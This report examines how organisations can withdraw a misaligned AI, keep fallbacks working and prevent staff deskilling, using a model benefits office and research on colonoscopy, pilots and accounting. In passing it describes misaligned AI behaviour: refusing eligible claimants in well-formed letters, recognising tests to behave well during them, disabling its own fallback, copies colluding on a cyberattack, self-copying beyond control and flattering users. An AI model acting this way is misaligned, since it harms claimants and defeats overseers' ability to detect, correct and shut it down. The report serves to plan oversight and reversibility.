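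Becker and Voss (2016), in *A Formal Model and Analysis of Feature Degradation in Fault-Tolerant Systems*, list graceful degradation alongside several other responses to a fault. A fail-silent part stops producing output, a fail-safe one moves to a harmless state, and a fail-operational one keeps working. A train that brakes when it loses its signal is fail-safe because a stationary train is usually harmless. A benefits office has no such harmless state, since people go hungry if it stops paying. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) similarly argues that a command system that refuses to act when its AI is unavailable may be safer than one that acts unchecked, but is still brittle if nothing can replace the AI.

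All of these designs prepare for failures that somebody foresaw. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, uses "graceful extensibility" for a system's ability to stretch when a surprise takes it beyond what its designers planned for. After a disaster with many casualties, for example, an emergency room changes its priorities and finds resources it doesn't normally use. Woods proposes measuring how much of a system's room for manoeuvre is already in use. When none is left, the system is saturated and may collapse suddenly.

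By that measure, the model office's 40 caseworkers are saturated even under normal conditions, because they can decide 4,000 claims a month and already do. Woods also argues that staff often compensate for a brittle system without their managers noticing, and that managers then cut the resources that kept it going. The evidence comes from case studies, including some of hospitals and military operations, so it shows that this happens but not how often.

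### Three assumptions that misalignment can break

Fallback designs usually assume that someone notices the fault, that parts fail independently, and that the backup doesn't share the main system's fault.

Shelton and Koopman explicitly assume that a component either provides its output or doesn't, and that other components quickly detect when it doesn't. They exclude components that supply well-formed but false information, as a misaligned AI does when it refuses an eligible claimant in a correctly formatted letter. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls a related problem silent degradation. In Shelby's example, a lender moves into a new market and its credit model scores the new customers inaccurately, but availability monitors show no problem because the model still answers every request on time. Shelby recommends setting limits for accuracy as well as downtime, testing the system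 on cases with known answers, and triggering the fallback when accuracy falls too low.

Such checks also have to be fast. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists a safety requirement that people or monitors detect and stop a dangerous action faster than the AI can carry it out. The model office's AI makes more than 500 decisions a day, so about 3,700 go through between weekly checks. Known-answer cases are also less useful for detecting a capable misaligned model than a drifting one, because the misaligned model may recognise them as tests.

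A misaligned component can also have negative value. In Shelton and Koopman's model, a failed part contributes zero, so losing a part never improves the system. But the harmful AI in the two-year example does more damage than it saves, so the office benefits from disabling it.

Independence matters most when an office relies on several checks. If three reviewers each miss one error in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one error in a million. If they are copies of one model, they may miss the same errors, and the rate could be as high as one in 100. Zhou and colleagues note that machines running the same software can all hit the same bug, and that adding enough copies to survive such failures is too expensive to be practical. An office that uses one model to decide claims, review refusals and answer complaints therefore has less protection than three independent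 checks would give. The problem is larger when many services use the same model.

The backup may share the fault of the system it replaces. An older model from the same developer may have learned from the same data or training signal, and a simple rule system built from the AI's past decisions would copy its mistakes. Switching to the backup can also fail. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which deals with upgrading AI components in systems such as robots, warns that a rollback available in principle may still fail because of corrupted data, mismatched software or a late trigger. A misaligned agent with access to the fallback might also disable it.

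The way back works only if all three conditions hold. Suppose the model office has an 80% chance of noticing the harm within a year, a 70% chance that its fallback does not share the fault and a 90% chance that the switch works. If the three are independent, the way back works in 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%, of harmful deployments. An office that considered only its monitoring would have estimated 80%. In the two-year example, paying for a way back was never the best choice when this figure was below 45%.

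### Partial and full withdrawal

A developer can sometimes restrict an AI instead of withdrawing it entirely. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of ways a developer that controls access to its model can restrict it after release.

| Restriction on | Examples | What it could mean for the model office |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block some users, or keep only approved ones | Only the disability team keeps access |
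| Frequency | Cap requests, users or applications | The AI decides at most 4,000 claims a month |
| Capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten memory, limit autonomy | The AI recommends and a caseworker decides |
| Uses | Prohibit high-stakes uses, cut links to other software | The AI no longer decides claims with irregular earnings |
| Everything | Pull the model, cut its power, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | The AI decides nothing |

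A partial restriction can preserve most of the service. If a fifth of the 20,000 claims involve irregular earnings, the 40 caseworkers can decide those 4,000 while the AI decides the other 16,000. This is safe only if the fault is confined to claims with irregular earnings. An AI that has treated one group wrongly may well be treating others wrongly too.

O'Brien and colleagues noted that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model, after three days. Few businesses depended on either by then, and O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would hesitate longer to withdraw a model that many businesses relied on. They advised developers to agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers in advance and write them into contracts. Such a customer might keep its access while others lost theirs, or go back to an earlier model, ordinary software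 or human operators. They also warned that in some areas, such as decisions to launch nuclear weapons, limiting the AI's role from the start may be wiser than relying on a fallback.

### The safe fallback proposal

A 2024 proposal for "safe fallback" rules turned this advice into a procedure. Its main example is a company that uses OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-5 to watch for attacks on its network.

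1. OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are colluding to launch a cyberattack.
2. It notifies every customer that uses GPT-5 for cyberdefence.
3. It immediately sends those customers' requests to the older GPT-4 instead, and adapts the prompts to suit the older model.
4. OpenAI makes its detection of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, more sensitive, and the company puts human security experts on call to check GPT-4's work.
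5. When OpenAI has stopped the threat, analysed it and fixed the cause, it brings GPT-5 back.

OpenAI and its customers would plan and test these steps in advance. Other triggers could be a serious bug, a jailbreak that spreads from system to system, or misuse that is hard to trace to particular users. The proposal would make developers pay for the preparation, because they keep much of the profit from uninterrupted service, while everyone would bear the harm from a catastrophe.

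The precedent for AI fallback systems is the backup power that regulators require of hospitals. A fallback assumes that people will notice the failure, that the backup will not share the fault, and that it can do the same job. Backup power meets these assumptions unusually well, because a power cut is obvious and a diesel generator runs independently of the grid and supplies the same electricity. An older AI kept as a fallback does the job less well, may share the newer one's fault, and has to take over while the newer one still appears to be working.

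The proposal was based on only about 15 hours of work, and its author was not confident in the ideas. One doubt was whether AI would be widely deployed by the time misalignment became most dangerous. That doubt has weakened, because a survey by two UK regulators, published in November 2024 and cited by Shelby, found that around three quarters of UK financial firms were already using AI. A more serious doubt is that safe fallback works only for AI that runs on servers under someone's control. If a model has copied itself elsewhere, or if anyone can download it, its developer cannot redirect its users to something safer.

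### What developers and operators have built since

*Beyond Training* reports that Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Google all document how they retire AI services, and that OpenAI emails customers and gives them a transition period. These arrangements are for planned retirements. In an emergency there may be no time for a transition, and a customer without a tested substitute would have to find one that day.

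*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how a bank could choose substitute models in advance. For each model in use, the bank identifies the next-best model from a different provider at the skill it needs. The gap between their Elo ratings, a type of score borrowed from chess, measures how much performance on that skill the bank would lose by switching. The method is mainly meant for outages and sudden policy changes, and a high skill rating is weak evidence that a substitute is better aligned.

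Switching to another AI is easier if the operator has designed for it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* recommends converting every model's output into a common format and keeping important rules and thresholds out of the supplier's prompts and filters. An office that stored its income limits only in instructions written for one AI would have to rebuild them under pressure for the next one.

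*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) describes a digital health system with a very simple fallback. The AI normally chooses which intervention to offer each person. When it fails, the software picks one of the available interventions at random, with equal probability. Everyone still gets an intervention, and the researchers still get usable data. This method suits systems in which every option is acceptable. For example, a benefits office could use it to assign claims to caseworkers, but not to decide the claims.

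Most work on graceful degradation and fallback systems deals with outages, errors and upgrades, where something visibly changes. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 is closer to withdrawing a misaligned system because the model was still answering every request, though the company had to go back only one version.

### When the trusted model is old

The longer misalignment goes undetected, the further back a developer has to go to find an unaffected model. If the developer releases a new generation every six months and discovers misalignment 18 months after it first appeared, the last unaffected model is three or four generations back. The developer may also be unable to tell when the problem began. For such cases, O'Brien and colleagues include the option of withdrawing earlier versions along with the current one.

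An older model may still be good enough. Suppose the most recent model that the example office trusts can decide 8,000 simple claims a month. With the caseworkers' 4,000, the total is 12,000, above the floor of 10,000 that the office missed when it shut the AI down completely. If the office had to return to an even older model that could decide only 5,000, the total would be 9,000, and it would miss the floor again.

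Old models also become harder to use. The supplier may retire the version the office is counting on, so the contract has to guarantee access to it. The model may not work with newer software or reflect recent changes in benefits law. The office can catch these problems early by running the old model on a sample of recent claims every few months.

A current model from another company would be more capable, but the office may have no more reason to trust it. The better fallback depends on what caused the fault. Another company's model is less likely to share a mistake in one developer's training, such as the feedback signal that made GPT-4o flatter its users. A weaker or narrower system is safer if the cause is something capable models have in common, such as an ability to recognise tests and behave well during them.

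Ordinary software avoids both problems, if it still exists. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm replaces the fixed rules it uses to monitor payments with a machine-learning model and then scraps the rules, leaving it with nothing to fall back on. Shelby calls a fallback fictional if it exists only on paper, and applies the same test to human backups, which need enough competent staff and regular practice.

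### How long each service can wait

A self-driving car cannot wait even a few seconds for a replacement system, so its fallback has to be loaded and running at all times. This means paying for computer chips that do nothing most of the time. An AI tutor may not need a fallback, because a student can manage without the tutor for a day.

UK financial regulators require firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the most disruption it can bear. The model office could set its own tolerance by working out how quickly a queue would form. Suppose nobody should wait more than a month for a decision. With the old model and the caseworkers together, the office decides 12,000 of the 20,000 claims it receives each month, so the queue grows by 8,000 a month. It reaches the limit after six weeks, when the queue holds 12,000 claims, or a month's work. The caseworkers alone can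 decide only 4,000 claims a month, so the queue grows by 16,000 a month and reaches the limit in about a week.

The old model therefore gives the office about five weeks to investigate the fault or bring in staff. Payments are more urgent. People who live from one payment to the next cannot wait even a week, so the office needs last month's list ready on the day it switches the AI off.

### Who lets the main system back in

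Some decisions to stop have to be automatic because a human would be too slow. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a filter that blocks instructions for making a new pathogen, since the damage is done once the text reaches the user. A decision to restart is rarely so urgent, and Han and Boyle would leave it to someone else. O'Brien and colleagues leave open how to divide this authority, but they list a ban on redeployment until an independent review approves it.

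*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* also requires that the operator be able to shut the AI down safely, regardless of its accuracy. If a technical or operational dependency has made this impossible, the operator must restore that ability before the AI resumes any work that matters for safety. If the ordinary shutdown has already failed and caused losses, the operator must isolate the AI another way, such as by cutting its network connection or revoking its credentials, and then remove the dependency before redeploying the AI.

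*Governed Capability Evolution* recommends treating any return as provisional, with monitoring and a working rollback, because tests before activation never cover everything. The repaired AI can first run in shadow mode, where it decides real claims but its decisions have no effect. Suppose it refuses 4,000 claims a month, and auditors check 300 of the refusals at random and find no errors. They can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its refusals are wrong, but that could still mean almost 40 people wrongly refused every month. Getting the figure below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks, which would occupy 30 of the 40 caseworkers for a month if a check takes as long as a decision. Even a perfect result is weaker evidence if the AI can tell it is in shadow mode.

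While the auditors work, the queue of claims grows, and the head of the office is held responsible. The supplier loses money for as long as its AI is out of service. Both have a reason to rush the AI's return, so neither should have the final say on it. Whoever does could at first limit the AI to a few thousand claims a month, as at its first launch.

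## Human skill after the work is handed over

Many fallback plans assume that people can still do the work, whether they are the model office's 40 caseworkers, the security experts on call, or the auditors who check a repaired AI. But people can lose an ability long before anyone needs the fallback, because a machine now does the work that kept them in practice. This loss is called deskilling, and nobody has a reason to notice it while the machine works.

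### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how automation in industrial plants and cockpits makes the operator's two remaining jobs harder. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Timing deteriorates without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner. But the operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this.

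Monitoring the system is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot stay focused for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing the values. And if a company installed the computer because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, its operator cannot check each decision in real time.

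Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously" rather than degrade gracefully, because a gradual decline is hard to notice. An office can degrade gracefully and still fail obviously if it loses functions one at a time and announces each loss. A misaligned AI that refuses claims in correctly formatted letters neither degrades gracefully nor makes its failure obvious.

The last irony is that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a human, may need the most spending on human training. A manager would have to defend that budget after years in which nobody had used the skill.

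### Skill, knowledge and newcomers

Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. This differs from an expert getting rusty. The essay *Deskilling, Upskilling, and Reskilling* separates the effects on individuals, organisations and society. For reversing a deployment, it helps to distinguish between individual skill, an organisation's knowledge and the supply of newly trained people.

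After an office hands claims work to an AI, its caseworkers can lose the skill to judge a claim with irregular earnings. The office can also lose knowledge even if every caseworker is still competent, for example when nobody remembers that such claims need a second check in April. And if it has hired no trainees since the AI arrived, it may have nobody to replace its current staff, however good they are. A refresher course helps with lost skill, but it cannot cover a task that everyone has forgotten or make up for the missing trainees.

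### Experts who use AI on some days

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it only on some days.

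Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 that doctors performed without it in the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Even with the AI on, the rate was only 25.3%.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and other things changed at the same time. The clinics performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this workload might explain the result. Rates also fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, as one would expect if those clinics' good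 results had been partly luck. The effect remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment could not rule out these explanations. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial is closer to a reversal because the doctors went back to working entirely without AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a less established measure than adenoma detection.

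| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

*Share of colonoscopies with a finding. The Polish and Norwegian figures use different measures.*

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in detection rates between the first and last phases in either group. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared after adjustment for which doctor performed each colonoscopy, because three doctors with lower detection rates performed few in the last phase. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28% to about 23%. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on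 it much.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026), in which unaided detection did not decline after the AI was introduced, though doctors may improve for other reasons over that time. A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

If the Polish effect is real, forgetting is an unlikely cause, because the doctors performed almost half of their later colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that, on days without it, the doctors became less motivated and less focused. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that such an effect may fade once the AI is gone. That would help an organisation that withdraws its AI, but while the AI runs, staff would be worse at noticing what the AI misses.

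### Pilots who fly by computer

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours.

The pilots' handling of the aircraft was mostly intact. Only two said they ever practised without both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows how to steer. Yet when they had to fly an arrival that way, they strayed off course on 1 of 48 assignments and missed 5 of 48 altitudes. With full automation, they never strayed off course and missed one altitude, but the differences were not statistically significant.

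The pilots did worse at thinking without the computer. None of them practised navigating with older radio equipment alone, and when they tried it, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of the aircraft's position in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work". When Casner and colleagues disabled the cockpit's warnings and made instruments fail, the pilots had trouble recognising the failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on such tasks.

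The experiment tested each pilot only once, so it cannot establish the claim in *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) that automation causes pilots to lose these skills. All 16 pilots said they had trained thoroughly in radio navigation, but nobody had measured their skill when they trained. An older study does support the distinction between handling and thinking. Casner and colleagues recount that in 1971 Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. Well-learned hand-eye skills held up, but memory for procedures and mental calculation deteriorated. Deciding benefit claims depends almost entirely on skills of the second kind.

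### People who are still learning

A newcomer has no skill to lose but may fail to acquire one. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 students learning mathematics (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Some students had GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, some had a version with instructions designed to protect learning, and others had no AI. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students attended a Turkish high school, and those with AI used it in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023.

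*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that during practice the ordinary chat window improved students' performance by 48% and the protective version by 127%. When Bastani and colleagues took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary version did 17% worse than those who had never had AI.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (June 2026) describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI users did particularly badly at diagnosing errors in code, which is the skill they would need to supervise an AI that writes it.

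Both experiments were short, so they are weak evidence about people who work with an AI for years. FutureEd is similarly cautious about *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper on students' use of AI for mathematics. It counts the paper as further evidence of harm but doesn't think it settles how much harm there is. Still, if the model office trains new caseworkers with the AI, it will learn little from their output about what they could do without it.

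### The firm that switched off its accounting software

Few researchers have studied an organisation that lost its automation. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied a Finnish IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees. The firm had used specialised software for about a decade to account for fixed assets, which are long-lasting property whose recorded value falls each year (depreciation). Finnish rules allow depreciation to differ between a company's accounts and its tax return. The mismatch grows and becomes hard to trace unless someone reconciles the two. The software calculated both figures, reconciled them and filled in the tax forms.

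In 2015 the firm replaced the system with a general accounting package that did none of this by default. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people between November 2016 and April 2017, including three employees who had used both systems.

One accountant had once done the calculations by hand but could no longer do them. Another had started after the software arrived and had never learned. Both had trusted the software completely and rarely opened the pages that explained its reasoning. The firm also sent them to seminars on changes in tax law, but they did not always learn much there because they knew the software would handle the changes.

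Before the switch, the firm ignored some of the accountants' requests for the new system, but the accountants also could not list everything they needed, because they did not know everything the old software did. The people planning the new system left out the function that allocated the differences between the two sets of depreciation figures, because they thought it was a "luxury feature". The accountants discovered that nobody had made these allocations for two years only after the balance sheet failed to match.

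The organisation lost knowledge as well as skill. The accountants didn't know the task existed, so they could not have asked for training in it.

To recover, they studied the regulations, copied the old software's tax form into a spreadsheet and checked their calculations against historical records, which they could still open in the old program. They solved problems together and wrote manuals for later cases and new colleagues. The firm sent them on chamber of commerce courses and, for the hardest cases, bought advice from the old software's maker. They could eventually run the process semi-manually. One accountant, who had previously handled fixed assets alongside other work, now spent most of the working day on them.

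The accounting manager was glad that the staff understood the work again, but still favored automation because profit margins were thin. The evidence for the episode is mainly three people's memories, and nobody tested their skills before or after.

It was also an easier case than withdrawing a misaligned AI. The old software had calculated correctly, so the accountants could check their work against its records. If the model office's caseworkers taught themselves from the AI's past decisions, they would learn to refuse eligible people.

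*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) explains how an accounting firm can drift into this position. As workers rely more on software, they pay less attention to what it does, to their own competence and to whether its output makes sense. Their skill erodes, which makes them rely on the software more. Both they and their managers may fail to notice the erosion.

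### The enrichment paradox

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) modelled a similar circle mathematically and reached a much more alarming conclusion: if AI becomes good enough, human ability collapses and is practically impossible to restore.

In their model, *H* is human capability, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Capability changes over time according to

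*dH/dt* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*.

The first part is learning. Its speed depends on *α* and on 1 − *D*, the share of tasks people still do themselves. Learning is slow when people know little, which is why the equation includes *H* + *ε*, and slows again as they approach mastery, which is why it includes 1 − *H*. The small allowance *ε* (0.01) makes it possible to learn from nothing. The second part is forgetting. Its speed depends on the rate *β*, how much skill people have, and the share of work delegated.

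Delegation changes according to

*dD/dt* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*.

Here *K* is the AI's capability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and *γ* measures how strongly they respond to the gap. *D̄* is the average delegation among everyone, and *δ* is the strength of peer pressure. The factor *D*(1 − *D*) keeps the delegated share between 0 and 1. Delegation thus lowers human capability, which widens the gap with the AI and leads to more delegation.

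Park and colleagues simulated 100 people at different values of *K*. When *K* was below 0.80, average capability stayed above 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when *K* was 0.85 and at 0.16 when *K* was 0.90. They call the point of steepest decline, about 0.85, a critical threshold. They also report that when *K* was 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more capability.

That last figure reflects a rise in capability from 0.159 to 0.305, which is still well below Park and colleagues' resilience threshold of 0.5. Only the 40% requirement exceeds the threshold, at 0.528.

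The threshold also depends on where people start, because in the equations full human competence and full dependence are both stable whenever *K* is below 1. The simulations began with capability (*H*) near 0.8 and delegation (*D*) near 0.1. With the baseline values of *γ* and *δ*, which are equal, delegation initially grows if *K* is greater than *H* − *D*, or 0.7. If capability had started at 0.9, delegation would have grown only if *K* were above 0.8. The sensitivity tests of the threshold vary the model's rates and the range of tasks AI can do, but not this starting point. The threshold doesn't help anyone decide which current systems to worry about, since GPT-4.1 had already reached 0.96 in April 2025 by the paper's measure, which divides AI test scores by human ones.

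The link to real deskilling is weak. Park and colleagues estimate the forgetting rate in each of four fields from a single decline, using

*β* = −ln(1 − decline) / time.

Fitting one unknown to one number always gives a perfect match, as the paper acknowledges. For the Polish doctors, a 21% relative decline over 12 weeks works out to about 2% a week. If that continued for a year, the doctors would find adenomas in only about 10% of colonoscopies, and nobody has observed a decline like that.

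Two of the other declines do not measure lost capability. For pilots, the model treats a 38% failure rate on awareness tasks as a 38% loss of ability. But if every pilot slipped from just above the pass mark to just below it, all of them would fail despite losing very little ability. The 17% from Bastani and colleagues is the difference between two groups of students, not a decline from either group's earlier ability.

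Park and colleagues also fit the first equation to 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet access as a proxy for delegation. They count three parameters for this equation and 16 for a simpler model of steady decline. But the 16 include a starting value for each country, and the three leave these values out even though the equation also needs them. A link between internet access and falling scores would not show that there is a threshold for AI.

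### Is lost skill gone for good?

Park and colleagues' equation does not support their most important claim for reversibility, that people cannot relearn the skills they have lost. They write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. With their baseline rates (*α* = 0.05 and *β* = 0.03), full delegation reduces capability from 0.9 to 0.1 in about 73 time steps. If the AI then disappears and people do all the work themselves, capability returns to 0.9 in about 85 steps.

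Solving the equation gives about 92 steps to reach 0.5, even starting from zero. Park and colleagues put this at about 2,000 steps in one passage and give a recovery time of 77.8 in another. The larger figure equals 1/(*αε*), which assumes that the slow initial pace never increases. In the model, then, people stay dependent mainly because they keep delegating.

The model assumes that recovery starts slowly. But every surgeon and caseworker began with no skill at the job, and schools and employers routinely train such people with teachers, textbooks and supervised practice, which the model represents only through *ε*. When Park and colleagues raise *ε* to 0.25, recovery takes only 28 steps. They conclude that policy should protect training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships, which is sensible advice even if the threshold does not exist. An office whose caseworkers are rusty can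 retrain them if somebody still knows how to teach the job. If nobody does, the office may have to work out the job again, as the Finnish accountants partly did.

Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis that still needs long-term studies. Their best-supported and least surprising conclusion is that practice helps preserve skill.

### Ways to stay in practice

MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) notes that system developers have struggled for decades with how to preserve rarely used skills cheaply, especially in the military, where soldiers prepare for tasks they may never perform for real. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling by AI.

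Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends more manual flying during quiet phases of flight. Such advice has to specify which skill to practise. Of the 16 pilots Casner and colleagues surveyed, 11 at least sometimes flew without the autopilot, but none practised navigating without the computer, which they had more trouble with than flying by hand.

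In the model office, caseworkers already decide a fifth of all claims without AI. If the AI takes every claim with irregular earnings, they will practise only on easy ones. Assigning them a random fifth instead would give each caseworker about 20 irregular claims a month without extra staff. They also need to learn whether their decisions were right. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell although they worked unaided almost half the time, so the amount of practice may matter less than whether anyone checks the results.

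Drills can prepare people for a sudden shutdown. In simulations by Park and colleagues, making the AI unavailable a quarter of the time raised final capability from 0.127 to 0.346. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. An announced drill with the AI switched off avoids this problem. Planting wrongful refusals among the AI's decisions would be better practice for spotting misalignment, but it could damage operators' trust.

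Simulators allow people to practise rare emergencies safely. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but training fast reactions requires a realistic and expensive one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended also teaching general strategies for solving problems. For the model office, old claims with names removed would make a cheap simulator, as long as experts had checked the answers.

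A tool can also give hints and leave the answer to the person. According to Park and colleagues, the protective version of GPT-4 in the Turkish experiment did this, and its users did no worse than other students after it was taken away. Offering an explanation is less effective because people may not read it, as happened with the Finnish accountants' help pages. But a tool that makes caseworkers reach every decision themselves saves them less time, so it suits trainees better than an office that bought AI to employ fewer people.

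Whichever method it chooses, the office should test its staff before the AI arrives. Without a baseline, it will struggle, as Casner and colleagues did, to tell lost skill from skill that staff never had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%, it needs about 430 test claims before the AI arrives and 430 after. Divided among 40 caseworkers, that is about 11 claims per person in each round.

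### Skills not worth keeping

Practice takes time from other work, and many skills can be lost without harm. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give cursive handwriting and changing gears by hand as examples. Workers may also gain new skills in exchange. Their 2018 study cites research in which business software did not deskill its users, and other research in which people lost knowledge of a task but learned more about the system that performed it. Rinta-Kahila told iTnews, in *AI and skillsets*, that people have to accept their reliance on technology and decide which skills to retain.

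Park and colleagues tested the idea that people could put the time they save into another skill. In an extended model with two skills, total capability rose slightly when people did this, but only while the AI was good at one skill and poor at the other. Once the AI was good at both, people's ability in both collapsed. This result has the same weaknesses as the original model, but the concern is reasonable, because an AI that can do many kinds of work leaves fewer skills that people have to practise.

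A skill still matters if anyone depends on a person's ability to do the task, even when a machine can do it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues consider skill erosion a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand. To keep a deployment reversible, people need to retain the skills that the fallback requires and the skills to recognise harmful decisions.

The model office can let its caseworkers forget how to calculate a payment by hand, because simple software can do that and anyone can check it. It should keep their ability to judge whether a builder's irregular cash income disqualifies a family, because its AI misjudged such cases. It also needs a few trainees to learn this before the experienced caseworkers retire.

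## Manual processes kept alongside the AI

A parallel manual process is a way of doing the same work without the AI, which the organisation keeps staffed and practised while the AI runs. A caseworker who can still judge a difficult claim also needs a way to receive it, look up the evidence, record a decision and get the claimant paid. Caseworkers can use ordinary databases and email for this, as long as no step depends on the AI.

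An organisation may lack such a process even if a person approves every decision the AI makes. Suppose the model office asked its 40 caseworkers to approve all 20,000 decisions a month. Each would approve 500, five times as many as they can decide without the AI. If the office then switched off the AI, they could decide at most 4,000 claims a month. They would probably manage fewer, because they would be used to reading the AI's summaries instead of the claimants' documents. The office can test this by giving an approver a new claim while the AI is off and timing how long the claimant waits for a decision.

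### Three levels of readiness

The model office's caseworkers already decide a fifth of all claims by hand. To prepare to decide the rest by hand, the office could write instructions, keep trained people on call, or employ more caseworkers who decide claims by hand all the time. The costs below assume that the AI saves $10 million a year because the office no longer employs 160 caseworkers, who cost $62,500 each.

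| Level | What the office adds | Extra cost per year | Claims decided after a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | One person who keeps the manual, the forms and a list of urgent claims up to date | $62,500 | 4,000 a month until new staff are ready, after about six months |
| Trained staff on call | 60 former caseworkers in other jobs at the agency, who practise ten days a year | About $170,000 | 10,000 a month after about two weeks |
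| More claims always decided by hand | 60 caseworkers | $3.75 million | 10,000 a month from the first day |

Instructions are easy to write, but staff may not follow them. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021), in *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, spoke to 16 people at an English teaching hospital that had lost its electronic pathology system for three weeks. The hospital had formal guidance for an outage, but staff relied mostly on informal workarounds. The hospital recorded no harm to patients, though staff disagreed about whether a major safety incident could have happened.

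Keeping people on call costs the agency little because they do other useful work for most of the year. But the agency has to train replacements for those who retire or move away, and when it calls people in, it loses their other work. People can also forget procedures within months, so the office should spread the ten practice days over the year.

### Services that lost their computers

Cyberattacks and fires have forced hospitals and governments to work by hand for weeks or months. Their staff also lost records, email and sometimes telephones, which an office can keep when it withdraws an AI. But doctors and nurses were already making the decisions themselves, while an office that withdraws an AI may have relied on it to make them.

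In Ireland, the Health Service Executive (HSE) switched off its entire network on 14 May 2021, after criminals encrypted some of its computers and demanded a ransom. The shutdown affected every HSE system, including those the attackers had not reached, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). The HSE needed 130 days to restore 99% of its applications. About half were back after a month, according to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review the HSE's board commissioned. The response teams had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, so they could not start with the most important ones.

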